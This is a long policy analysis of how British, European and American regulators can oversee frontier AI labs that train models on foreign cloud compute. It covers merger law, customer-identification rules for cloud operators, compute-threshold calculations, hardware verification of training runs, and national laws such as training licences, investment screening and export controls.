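Parliament has changed the thresholds since most of these decisions. The turnover threshold has been £100 million since January 2025. There is also a "hybrid" test, under which one company must supply at least 33 per cent of some goods or services in the UK (Latham & Watkins, *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime*, 2026) and have UK turnover of more than £350 million. The other company needs only some link to the UK, such as being a British company or doing business there.

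The hybrid test could close much of the gap. It would cover the London lab, even if the lab had no British customers, as long as its American operator held a third of a British market. Microsoft and Amazon might each qualify, since they are two of the largest cloud providers in the UK, but a smaller American operator probably would not.

The labs' revenue has also grown. OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion. The CMA withheld the British figure, but if Britain supplied 4 per cent of the total, OpenAI's British revenue was already above the £100 million threshold. Anthropic said in 2025 that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, and at that level it would need less than 3 per cent from Britain to pass the threshold. Anthropic has published no current British figure, but it has very likely passed the threshold.

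Higher revenue could change the outcome for Amazon and Anthropic, because the CMA would have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, which it left open in 2024. The CMA would also need a new deal to review, or a change that raised Amazon's level of control. Higher revenue would not change the decisions on Google or Mistral, since the CMA found no material influence in either case. In Germany, OpenAI presumably now has substantial operations, but the Bundeskartellamt would still need to show that Microsoft's influence had grown. It said in 2023 that it would look again if that happened.

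Microsoft's influence through compute appears to have shrunk. According to Microsoft, an agreement announced in April 2026 lets OpenAI offer all its products on any company's cloud and makes Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the terms for the API had not changed until then. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud provider, and new OpenAI products will normally appear on its cloud first. However, OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27 per cent. If a regulator found today that Microsoft had a high level of influence, that influence would probably rest more on ownership and less on compute than it did in March 2025.

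British and German regulators appear to have made no further merger decisions on compute partnerships as of early December 2026. A 2025 German decision about airlines is still relevant. The Bundeskartellamt reviewed Lufthansa's purchase of 10 per cent of the Latvian airline air Baltic. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that the office found significant influence because Lufthansa also gained rights in air Baltic's decision-making and the two airlines expanded an agreement to lease aircraft with their crews. A cloud company with a small stake in a lab and a large compute contract could be in a similar position. In Britain, the government has proposed clearer limits on the tests, but Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime* argues that the CMA could still have opened its AI cases under those limits.

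Other authorities have said less about control. The EU's merger rules require actual control, so material influence is not enough, and Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had avoided an EU merger investigation. In the United States, where both companies are based, Federal Trade Commission staff (2025) published a study of partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers, but a staff study does not decide whether a deal is a merger.

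### A test of competition, not of safety

Even where a regulator has jurisdiction, merger law lets it protect only competition. The CMA worried that Microsoft might deny OpenAI's models to rivals in cloud computing or office software. It did not ask whether Microsoft could make OpenAI skip a safety test, or whether a British official could find out about a dangerous training run. If it had found both control and harm to competition, it could ultimately have blocked or changed the deal, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to test a model.

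The CMA's findings on influence also concern commercial decisions. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The CMA agreed that OpenAI chose its own models and research. The best-documented case of a compute supplier's influence therefore shows an effect on what a lab could sell and whom it could work with. The published decision does not establish influence over training or safety, though such influence is plausible, since a supplier that can delay sales can presumably delay a training run too.

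Competition and safety can even conflict. A government can easily monitor a lab that trains everything with one operator, because a single company has the records. Dividing the work among four operators helps competition, but officials then have to combine four sets of records to see what the lab is doing. Regulators applying merger law can also overlook a dangerous lab that sells very little. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, but such a lab could still build a harmful model.

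The cases do show that an allied regulator can get information from foreign labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft answered formal demands from the CMA under section 109 of the Enterprise Act, and the CMA read internal documents that neither the public nor other governments had seen. It learned of Google's side letter only because it was already asking Anthropic about Amazon. But it could make these demands only as part of an inquiry into a possible merger, and it asked about contracts and commercial strategy.

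The same regulators also have powers that do not depend on a merger. In September 2024 the Bundeskartellamt brought Microsoft under Germany's stricter rules for the largest digital companies, which let the regulator prohibit certain conduct directly. One reason it gave was that Microsoft's strength in cloud services helped the company form partnerships with AI developers such as OpenAI (Bundeskartellamt, 2024). If Microsoft used its compute contracts to shut out rivals, the regulator could act without first proving that Microsoft had acquired anything.

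British consumer law has an even simpler trigger. On the day Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that consumer protection law applied to it. Meta must describe the product clearly and offer fair terms, whatever its UK turnover and whoever owns its data centres. But these duties cover how a company treats its customers, and would give the CMA little reason to ask how Meta trained the model.

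## What a regulator can learn about training done abroad

The CMA could read OpenAI's internal documents because it had a possible merger to review. A safety regulator would instead want to know what a lab is training now, on how many chips, and how it is testing the result. Much of the disagreement about foreign compute is about whether a regulator can find this out. People who think foreign machines put a lab out of reach assume that the regulator has to take the lab's word for it. Those who think authority follows the lab and its customers reply that documents are enough for most purposes, wherever the chips are. If real power lies with the data center operator's government, that government can also get evidence from the operator.

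For the London lab that trains in a Norwegian data centre run by a US company, the possible sources compare as follows.

| Source | What it can show | Who could falsify or withhold it | Which government gets it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own reports | Purpose, training data, tests, results, total compute | The lab | The UK or the EU, if its law requires the report |
| The operator's records | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and probably whether they are training a model | The operator, or a lab that rents through another company | The United States or Norway |
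| Technical checks on the chips | For now, little more than electricity use and rough location | Whoever has physical access to the chips, or their designer | Norway for electricity use; otherwise whoever runs the check |

### What the lab reports

The lab's staff know far more about the training than anyone else, and only they can explain what a model is for, which data they left out and why they repeated a test.

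Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's AI Act, a US executive order that is no longer in force and Britain's voluntary testing of models all relied on labs' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that labs have growing incentives to obscure what they report.

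A lab can also leave things out, as OpenAI did when it failed to send the EU a required report about an incident in May 2026. But lying to a regulator is risky for a lab with hundreds of employees, because any of them might later tell the truth and internal documents can contradict the official account.

When a lab trains on machines in Norway rather than Wales, the regulator loses an easy way to check how many chips there are. An inspector could walk into the Welsh data centre and count them, but could not tell what they were computing by looking at them. To learn that, the inspector would need the lab's logs, which the regulator can demand in London wherever the machines are.

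### What the operator can see

An operator that rents out chips has to count them to bill its customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed using these counts for oversight. The US government would require operators to verify the identity of customers who rent a lot of compute, as banks must do with their clients. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to check who was renting their most advanced chips.

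Under such a scheme, the London lab would have to prove its identity before renting a large cluster, and probably also name its owners and state the purpose of the work. The operator would then add up the lab's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and convert them into total operations. It could set an alert for when the lab had used, say, half of the threshold. It would also keep records, look for signs of fraud and report any customer that matched the government's high-risk profile. The government could tell the operator to refuse or cut off dangerous customers.

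Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese companies from American clouds, as a bill then before Congress would have done. Nobody can take back an exported chip, but a cloud operator can see how much compute each customer uses and stop a rental at any time. A ban would also give Chinese companies a reason to go to suppliers the United States can't monitor.

The next year, Heim and colleagues went further and wanted operators to check what customers do, as well as who they are, and to help enforce the rules. They point out that airlines already check passengers' identities and turn some away, and that cloud companies already have to report child abuse images. They think an operator can use data it mostly already has to work out whether a job is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job has used.

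According to Ansari, software trained on data from an MIT supercomputer recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. However, the supercomputer's users weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software on users who are.

An operator can't tell what data the lab is training on, or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, unless it can see the lab's code and data. A regulator can therefore use the operator's records to check how much the lab computed, but can't reliably use them to judge how carefully it worked.

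The operator may not be a neutral source of information either, because it earns money from the lab and may own part of it. Some labs, such as Google DeepMind, belong to the same company as their operator. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to compute that a company supplies to itself, which closes a loophole, but the resulting records would still be a company's reports about itself. A customer can also hide by renting chips through a third party, as Tencent allegedly did with Datasection's.

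### Nine days to the EU's threshold

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, the speed of the chips, in operations per second, is the speed of the car. Anyone with both figures can work out how long a regulator has before a training run crosses a legal threshold.

Consider a hypothetical training run on a cluster of 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, about as many advanced chips as Datasection was reported to be installing. The assumptions are that each chip can do 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and that the run achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.

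- Speed of the cluster: 15,000 × 2.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.32 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP: 10²⁵ ÷ (1.32 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 758,000 seconds, or just under nine days

At 30 per cent utilisation the run would take nearly 12 days. Either way, it could be over before the EU's two-week notification deadline, if the lab counted the two weeks from the day it crossed the threshold. An honest lab would notify the EU earlier, once it knew it would cross. A less honest one could finish, copy the weights to London and delete them from the rented machines before any regulator heard of the model. An operator that reported only when it sent its monthly bill would not alert a regulator any sooner.

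An operator that watched the count could give an earlier warning. On the same assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.2 million B200 chip-hours, so a warning set at half that amount would go off on the fifth day. The operator may not know how efficiently the lab uses its chips, and if it cautiously assumed perfect efficiency, its count would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 1.3 million chip-hours, or three and a half days. A government would still have very little time to read a report, decide whether to worry and contact another government.

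A rule based on cluster size would help, because an operator can report a large rental before the customer has computed anything. The threshold would have to be low enough to cover such rentals, though. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The 15,000 chips have a maximum speed of 3.3 × 10¹⁹, about a third of that, so they could have done enough computation to pass the EU's threshold every nine days without reaching the US threshold for reporting a cluster.

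The size of a cluster is a poor basis for a lab's main legal duties, however, because a smaller cluster can train the same model if it runs for long enough. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. If the same 15,000 chips were divided equally between Norway, Sweden and Canada, each country would host about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the training. A law that applied the threshold to each site separately would not cover this run, even though the finished model would be over the threshold. The threshold should therefore count all the compute that went into the model, wherever the lab used it.

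EU law adds up the compute used for initial training, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, whereas most estimates of training compute include only the final large run. The new American rule on remote access adds up the capacity of the chips in linked data centres, but doesn't measure how much computing a customer has done with them.

Only the lab knows the total computing power used to train a model. An operator knows its own share, and it records use by customer rather than by model, so nine days of heavy use could mean one large model or several smaller ones. Egan and Heim wanted operators to cooperate with each other and with the government to prevent evasion, and asked the US government to explain how operators could share information without breaking antitrust law. When the operators are in different countries, their governments would also have to share the information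 they receive.

Even an exact count of the compute used to train a model would not show that the model is dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* treats a threshold as a filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

### The American customer-identification rule that never arrived

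The United States came close to adopting part of Egan and Heim's scheme. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, mainly out of concern about hackers who rented American servers. Executive Order 14110 then called for the companies to also report foreigners who used their servers to train powerful AI models.

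The Commerce Department combined the two in a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* quotes the proposed requirement that cloud companies report any transaction they knew of with a foreign person that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" useful for cyberattacks. The duties would also have applied to companies around the world that resell American cloud services, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin in *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*. The proposal would have let the government bar individual foreigners, or whole countries, from using those services.

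If the London lab's model had met that description, the operator would have reported it to the US government. The British and Norwegian governments would have learned of it only if the US government passed the report on. The operator would not have reported an American lab training in the next hall, because that lab was not a foreign customer. Heim and colleagues recommended covering domestic customers too, since an American model can be just as dangerous.

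Industry disliked the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that it defined the covered services incoherently and ignored how little some providers can find out about their customers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that it would divert money and attention from real security work. ITIF also doubted that the proposal would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and went unnoticed for a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* warned that treating foreigners differently would encourage them to rent computing power through Americans or invent American identities.

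These are good objections to a rule that covers everyone who rents a server, but they are much weaker against one that covers only huge training runs. A hacker can rent a server in a few minutes with a false name, but a customer who wants 15,000 of the newest chips has to negotiate a contract worth many millions of dollars, and the operator will want to know who will pay. A front company could still get through, so the operator would have to find out who owned the customer and who was using the chips.

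The comment period closed in April 2024, and by early December 2026 the Commerce Department appears to have neither finished nor withdrawn the rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. That removed the instruction behind the AI reports, but the customer checks rest on an order he issued in 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. More than a year later, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, published by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still described the final rule as yet to come.

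Export controls have brought back customer checks. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to find out whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

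The American government should therefore learn more about where its chips are and who uses them. But the November rule has a different purpose from the 2024 proposal. Once the operator in Norway establishes that the London lab isn't owned or controlled from an embargoed country, the rule gives the operator no evident reason to tell Washington what the lab is training.

### Checks on the chips themselves

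Technical checks could one day let a regulator verify a training run without trusting either the lab or the operator. Ansari's April review covers 20 proposals for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each by how close it is to working. The proposals below bear most directly on what a foreign regulator could learn.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
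| Inspecting the site | Which chips are there | Deployable now | Takes many inspectors, and needs the host state's consent |
| Measuring electricity use | That a large cluster is busy | Deployable now, for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
| Timing a chip's replies to signals | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term | Someone might fake the location with special equipment |
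| Counting operations on the chip | How much compute a run used | Needs research | Existing counters don't resist tampering |
| Signed statements about the software | Which program ran, perhaps including a safety test | Needs research | Existing versions protect one chip at a time |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the lab's training log is genuine | Needs research | No protocol is yet both secure and efficient |

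Electricity use is the easiest to measure. If each of the 15,000 B200s draws about a kilowatt, the chips alone use 360,000 kilowatt-hours a day, a hundred times what Ansari reports for BLOOM, an early large language model. Norway could get this figure from the site's meter without asking the lab. But a weather centre with a similar cluster would produce much the same readings, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring electricity would raise false alarms.

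The location check works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip responds to a server in Oslo within a millisecond, it can't be in Singapore. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check would help export officials more than safety regulators, but it could also establish where a lab trained its model, a fact Getty could not use to its advantage in London.

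Counting operations on the chip would do most to help a regulator learn the total computation used in training. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can interfere with them. A secure meter might take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough to matter. If chip companies had started when the review came out, secure meters would reach that point in late 2031 at the earliest.

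Signed statements would be especially valuable to a government with no access to the site. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a record of the software it ran. The London lab could send that record straight to a British regulator, which could check the signature without asking Norway or the operator. Britain would still have to trust Nvidia, an American company. The versions Ansari reviewed worked only on single chips, while a large training run needs thousands. Nvidia has said that a later generation would support more.

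An inspector can check a lab's training log by replaying part of the training. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used next. The inspector picks two saved copies, repeats the computation starting from the first, and sees whether it produces the second. If it does, that part of the log is probably accurate. Researchers have demonstrated the principle, but not a version that a regulator could rely on for the largest models.

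The checks that are ready now mostly help whoever controls the site or the operator, which is discouraging for cross-border oversight. Those that would help a distant regulator are still being researched. Ansari doesn't think they need to be perfect, because against an ordinary company it is enough to make cheating cost more than complying. A government could probably defeat the protection on a few chips in a laboratory, but doing so for thousands would be very hard, and inspectors might later find the damage. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same idea when they seal equipment.

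### Once the model is in use

The computing a lab does after training is harder to track, and the thresholds don't count it. Yet it can substitute for much of the training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it uses enough compute on each answer.

In September 2026, Ansari reviewed another 20 mechanisms, this time for models in use, with more encouraging results. Fifteen are "deployable" in the sense that they build on technology large providers already sell, but a regulator can't necessarily rely on them. Ansari found that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and that none of the 20 is adequate against a company backed by a state's resources. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards built into it. The ratings also involve some judgement. A second reviewer checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

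Identifying customers is also less useful once a model is in use. A training run is usually one long job for one large customer, which is hard for an operator to overlook. A model in use receives huge numbers of small requests, many sent automatically by other software, and each may come from a different user.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Egan and Heim argue that compute can be counted without sacrificing privacy, because the operator already has the figures. This is mostly right about individuals, because a scheme limited to jobs that cost tens of millions of dollars or more would cover few companies and hardly any private people.

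It is less accurate about trade secrets. A record of chip-hours shows when a lab starts a large run, how big it is and roughly when it will end, which a rival would want to know. The operator already has this information, but sending it to a government creates another place it could leak from. The receiving government may also favour its own labs. A British lab might accept that its operator knows its plans but object to sending them automatically to the US government, which has an interest in the success of OpenAI and Anthropic.

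Heim and colleagues note that oversight through operators may affect how well American companies can sell compute abroad, including to foreign public bodies. Data protection law also complicates sending records with personal details from Europe to the United States. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a short report that gives the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, if the government may use it only for safety. The CMA already handles information at least as sensitive when it reviews mergers.

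Looking inside the training run is much more intrusive. To check which data a lab used or whether it ran a test, someone has to see its code, its data or a secure summary of them, and the code and data are the most valuable things the lab owns. Technology that proves a single fact without revealing the rest would remove much of the conflict between verification and secrecy, but it doesn't yet work at the necessary scale. Until it does, a regulator is probably better off asking the lab for this material directly, under legal duties of confidence, than asking an operator that may sell competing products.

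Monitoring a model in use is the most intrusive of all, because its users may be asking about their health or their marriage. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

Some hardware proposals would also enforce rules, not just provide information. A chip that stops working unless its licence is regularly renewed would be a powerful way to enforce a rule about training. It would also let the licence issuer, at present most likely the United States or an American company, switch off another country's computers. Governments that were alarmed when Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 are unlikely to buy such chips willingly. They might accept a meter that only counts computation, especially if they could read it themselves.

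## Laws a country can pass on its own to regain oversight

Secure meters on chips are years away, but a government can pass laws now that put duties on its own companies, without anyone's permission. Five kinds of law could restore some of the oversight a government loses when a lab trains abroad. The comparison below applies them to the London lab with the Norwegian data centre and the American operator.

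| Tool | Hook | What the regulator learns | What it can stop | Who could frustrate it | Would it drive labs away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice or licence before large training runs | Nationality of the lab | Plans, size, place, tests | The run, by an order to the lab (licence only) | Norway or the US could withhold evidence, but can't cancel the duty | Possibly, if licences are slow |
| Access clauses in compute contracts | Nationality of the lab | The operator's records | Rentals without the clause | The US could forbid disclosure; Norway could refuse inspectors | Unlikely, if operators accept the clause |
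| Investment screening | Nationality or local business of the target | Terms of the deal | The deal, even after completion | Another country could block a deal that Britain allows | It deters investors more than labs |
| Export controls | Territory; nationality for some dealings abroad | Who receives the technology, and why | Transfers abroad | The US could claim the same model through its chips | Likely, if it blocks foreign training |
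| Emergency powers | Territory and nationality | Whatever the order demands | A run, a release or a management decision | Whoever controls the machines | Likely, if the powers are vague |

### British law in December 2026

Britain can already screen investments and control exports, but it has no law written for frontier AI (the most capable models). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the session, included no such bill, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and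 the Regulation of AI* (2026) that British law does not target the companies that create and shape AI systems.

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law. Among these, the government has no statutory right to examine a model before release, too little control over training inside labs, and no power to halt a dangerous deployment. The committee also observes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". It is a committee of MPs, not a regulator, but few public bodies in allied countries have addressed the question of jurisdiction so directly. The observation ties authority to a company's headquarters and does not mention data centres. It is too sweeping as a statement of law, because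 the European Commission has questioned American labs on the grounds that they have European customers.

Britain is most likely to gain new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. The government promised to explore strengthening the bill to deal with AI incidents, near misses and loss of control in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October. Days later it tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The clause does not appear to have become law. Even if it does, British inspectors will still need American consent to enter offices in the United States.

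On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, saying Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models, which labs grant voluntarily, if Britain creates a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

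Reynolds's worry is reasonable when applied to American labs, which could sell elsewhere. It is a much weaker objection to a law that covers only labs based in Britain, because that law would place no new duty on OpenAI.

### A licence for training runs

The Outer Space Act 1986 shows how such a law could work. A British company that has a satellite launched from a foreign site needs a licence from the Civil Aviation Authority, even if the rocket and the launch company are foreign. Going ahead without a licence is a crime. The licence can require the company to report the date and place of the launch, admit inspectors to its own facilities and let them test its equipment.

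Parliament could write a law that covers training runs above a set number of operations instead of launches. Before starting a run on the chips in Norway, the London lab would tell a British regulator how large the run was, who operated the machines and which tests it planned. A regulator with licensing power could refuse permission, or require the lab to pause halfway and test the model. If the law required only notice, the regulator would get the same information but need another power to intervene. Either version would cover a model that the lab never sold, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

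The comparison with space is imperfect. The Outer Space Treaty makes Britain responsible for what its companies do in space, so Britain has to license them. No treaty makes it responsible for a British company's AI models, although international law allows it to regulate them.

The United States came close to a notification law. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) describe in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on any such run planned for the next six months. The duty would also have covered American companies' training runs abroad. President Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule.

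If the law required six months' notice of a training run, the regulator would know about the run before it began, whereas a large cluster can finish a run within the EU's two-week notification deadline. Labs could usually give this notice without delaying their work. Their plans do change, so the law would have to let them update a notice quickly.

Neither Norway nor the United States could release the lab from this duty. But a licence does not prove that the lab is telling the truth. The regulator could search the London office and prosecute directors who lied, but it would need the operator's help to get independent evidence.

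Defining "established" would also be difficult. If it covered every company with a London office, American labs might close theirs. If it covered only companies with British headquarters, Google DeepMind would be the hardest case, because it is based in London but belongs to a Californian company. Google could assign a training run to staff in California and say the run was not British. Parliament could extend the duty to runs that people in Britain direct, but it would be hard to determine who directs a run when teams on both sides of the Atlantic work on the same model.

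### Access clauses in compute contracts

Financial regulators have already faced the operator problem, since banks rent computing from the same American companies as AI labs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, specifies what banks' and insurers' cloud contracts must contain. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must let the bank's regulator inspect and audit the provider and copy documents. It must also name the countries where the provider stores and processes data.

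This part of the Act puts the duty on the bank. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer contracts with the required terms because they want the banks' business. A British AI law could likewise forbid a lab from renting more than a set number of chips unless the contract entitles the regulator to the operator's records. The contract would then require the American operator to give those records to the regulator, which would no longer have to wait for the American or Norwegian government to pass them on.

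The clause should set how long the operator and the lab must keep records, since a lab can delete a model from rented machines as soon as training ends. The operator's billing data take up little space. Saved copies of the model, which an inspector would need to replay part of the training, are larger but still cheap to store. For a model with a trillion weights, a full copy with everything needed to resume training is about 14 terabytes. Storing a hundred copies would cost roughly $30,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices of about two cents per gigabyte per month, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train such a model.

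American law generally forbids cloud companies from giving the contents of customers' files to a foreign government unless the customer consents. The contract should therefore include the lab's advance consent. Congress could still ban such disclosures, and the cloud company would then probably obey the ban and break the contract.

A contract also cannot replace Norway's permission for an inspection. EU financial law, for example, lets European overseers inspect a critical cloud provider's site outside the EU only if the provider agrees and the host country, once notified, does not object.

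It helps to settle these duties before a dispute. Bernabei and her co-authors recall that in 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI open a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break in before a court could hear the dispute, so nobody learned whether the government could have compelled Apple. A lab that had already agreed to disclosure would find it harder to resist.

Britain has less bargaining power than the EU had with its banks, because it has few labs that train large models. An operator short of chips might prefer a customer who asks for no special terms. Operators would probably accept a clause limited to the customer's name, chip-hours and dates, but they would be much harder to persuade to let British officials inspect the training run.

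### Screening investments that create dependence on compute

British and German competition regulators could not review some deals between labs and their suppliers because the labs did too little business locally. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 sets no minimum turnover, so the government can review the purchase of a British company however small its sales. It can also review the purchase of a foreign company that does business in Britain or supplies customers there.

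Buyers must notify the government before they take more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI. Ministers can also call in smaller deals that give the buyer material influence, the same low level of control that the CMA considered. They can do this up to five years after a deal, but must act within six months of learning about it. They can block the deal, reverse it or attach conditions, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

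Suppose the American operator bought 10 per cent of the London lab and signed an exclusive contract to supply it with compute. The operator would not have to notify anyone, but the government could call in the deal for review. It might approve the deal on condition that the lab keep copies of its weights in Britain and remain free to use a second operator. Ministers would see the contract and could learn of a dependence they had not known about. But they could act only against a risk to national security, and the review would not give them ongoing information about the lab's training.

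It is less clear whether the Act covers a compute contract that involves no shares. For the Act to apply, the compute operator must acquire a right or interest "in, or in relation to" the lab. A contract that gave the operator a say in the lab's plans might qualify, but an ordinary rental probably wouldn't. No published decision appears to have settled the question.

The government has used the Act against transfers of knowledge as well as purchases of companies. Its first outright ban, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That November it ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 per cent of a semiconductor factory in Newport that it had taken over in 2021.

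The EU has no single authority of this kind, so each member state decides which investments to block. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that requires all 27 states to screen foreign investments in a common list of sensitive areas, including certain AI technologies. It also covers purchases by European companies that foreigners control, which closes a loophole. States have about 18 months to prepare once the regulation is in force, so the new duties cannot apply before mid-2027.

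The regulation still covers investment, so it would help if an American operator wanted to buy a large part of a French lab, but not if it became the lab's only supplier. Microsoft's purchase of Mistral's bonds in 2024 would probably have been too small to fall under it. The London lab is outside the European rules unless it has a subsidiary in the EU. To cover dependence on compute directly, Britain or the EU would have to add long, exclusive supply contracts to the list of deals that need review.

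### China's reversal of the Manus purchase

China has gone further than any allied government in using investment screening to keep hold of a developer that had left the country. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, makes AI agents that browse the web and write reports. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

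On 8 January China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, and on 27 April the authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The planning agency behind the ban gave no reasons, ABC News reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. China banned the deal even though Meta had promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

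Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators considered where Manus's technology, engineers and data came from, not just its Singapore address. Chinese law defines control broadly enough to include the ability to influence a company's technology. Zhou infers that officials were also worried about exports of AI know-how, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese law. He thinks the ban on the deal was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under the 2021 screening rules.

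China could apply pressure that a British minister could not. Officials called the two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's office in Singapore. Meta also risked losing business in China, where advertisers supplied about 11 per cent of its revenue in 2024.

China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus worked. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase, and it returned to independent operation. The founders are back in control, but the company's final ownership is unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations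 After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

The location of computing power does not seem to have mattered. Manus had mostly built its product on other companies' models, and China wanted to keep the people and their methods. If the London lab moved to Canada and then agreed to an American takeover, Britain could review the sale if the lab still did business or had customers in Britain. But ministers could not hold the founders in London to make them comply, and an order against two North American companies would be hard to enforce if neither had much to lose in Britain.

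### Export controls on models and know-how

A home state can also control what leaves the country. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, including over a network. Ministers can change the list without waiting for other countries, as they did in 2024 when they added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. They do not appear to have added AI model weights.

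A British export control on weights would not stop a lab from training in Norway, because the finished weights are created there and the lab imports them when it copies them to London. The lab does export training code, data and instructions at the start. If ministers put the code on the export control list, the lab would need permission before it could train in Norway, and the export licence would work much like a training licence. The licence would have to cover the whole project, because engineers may change the code many times a day.

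The Act also lets ministers control some of British companies' dealings abroad. Ministers could perhaps use this power to stop the lab from sending its model directly from Norway to a buyer in a third country.

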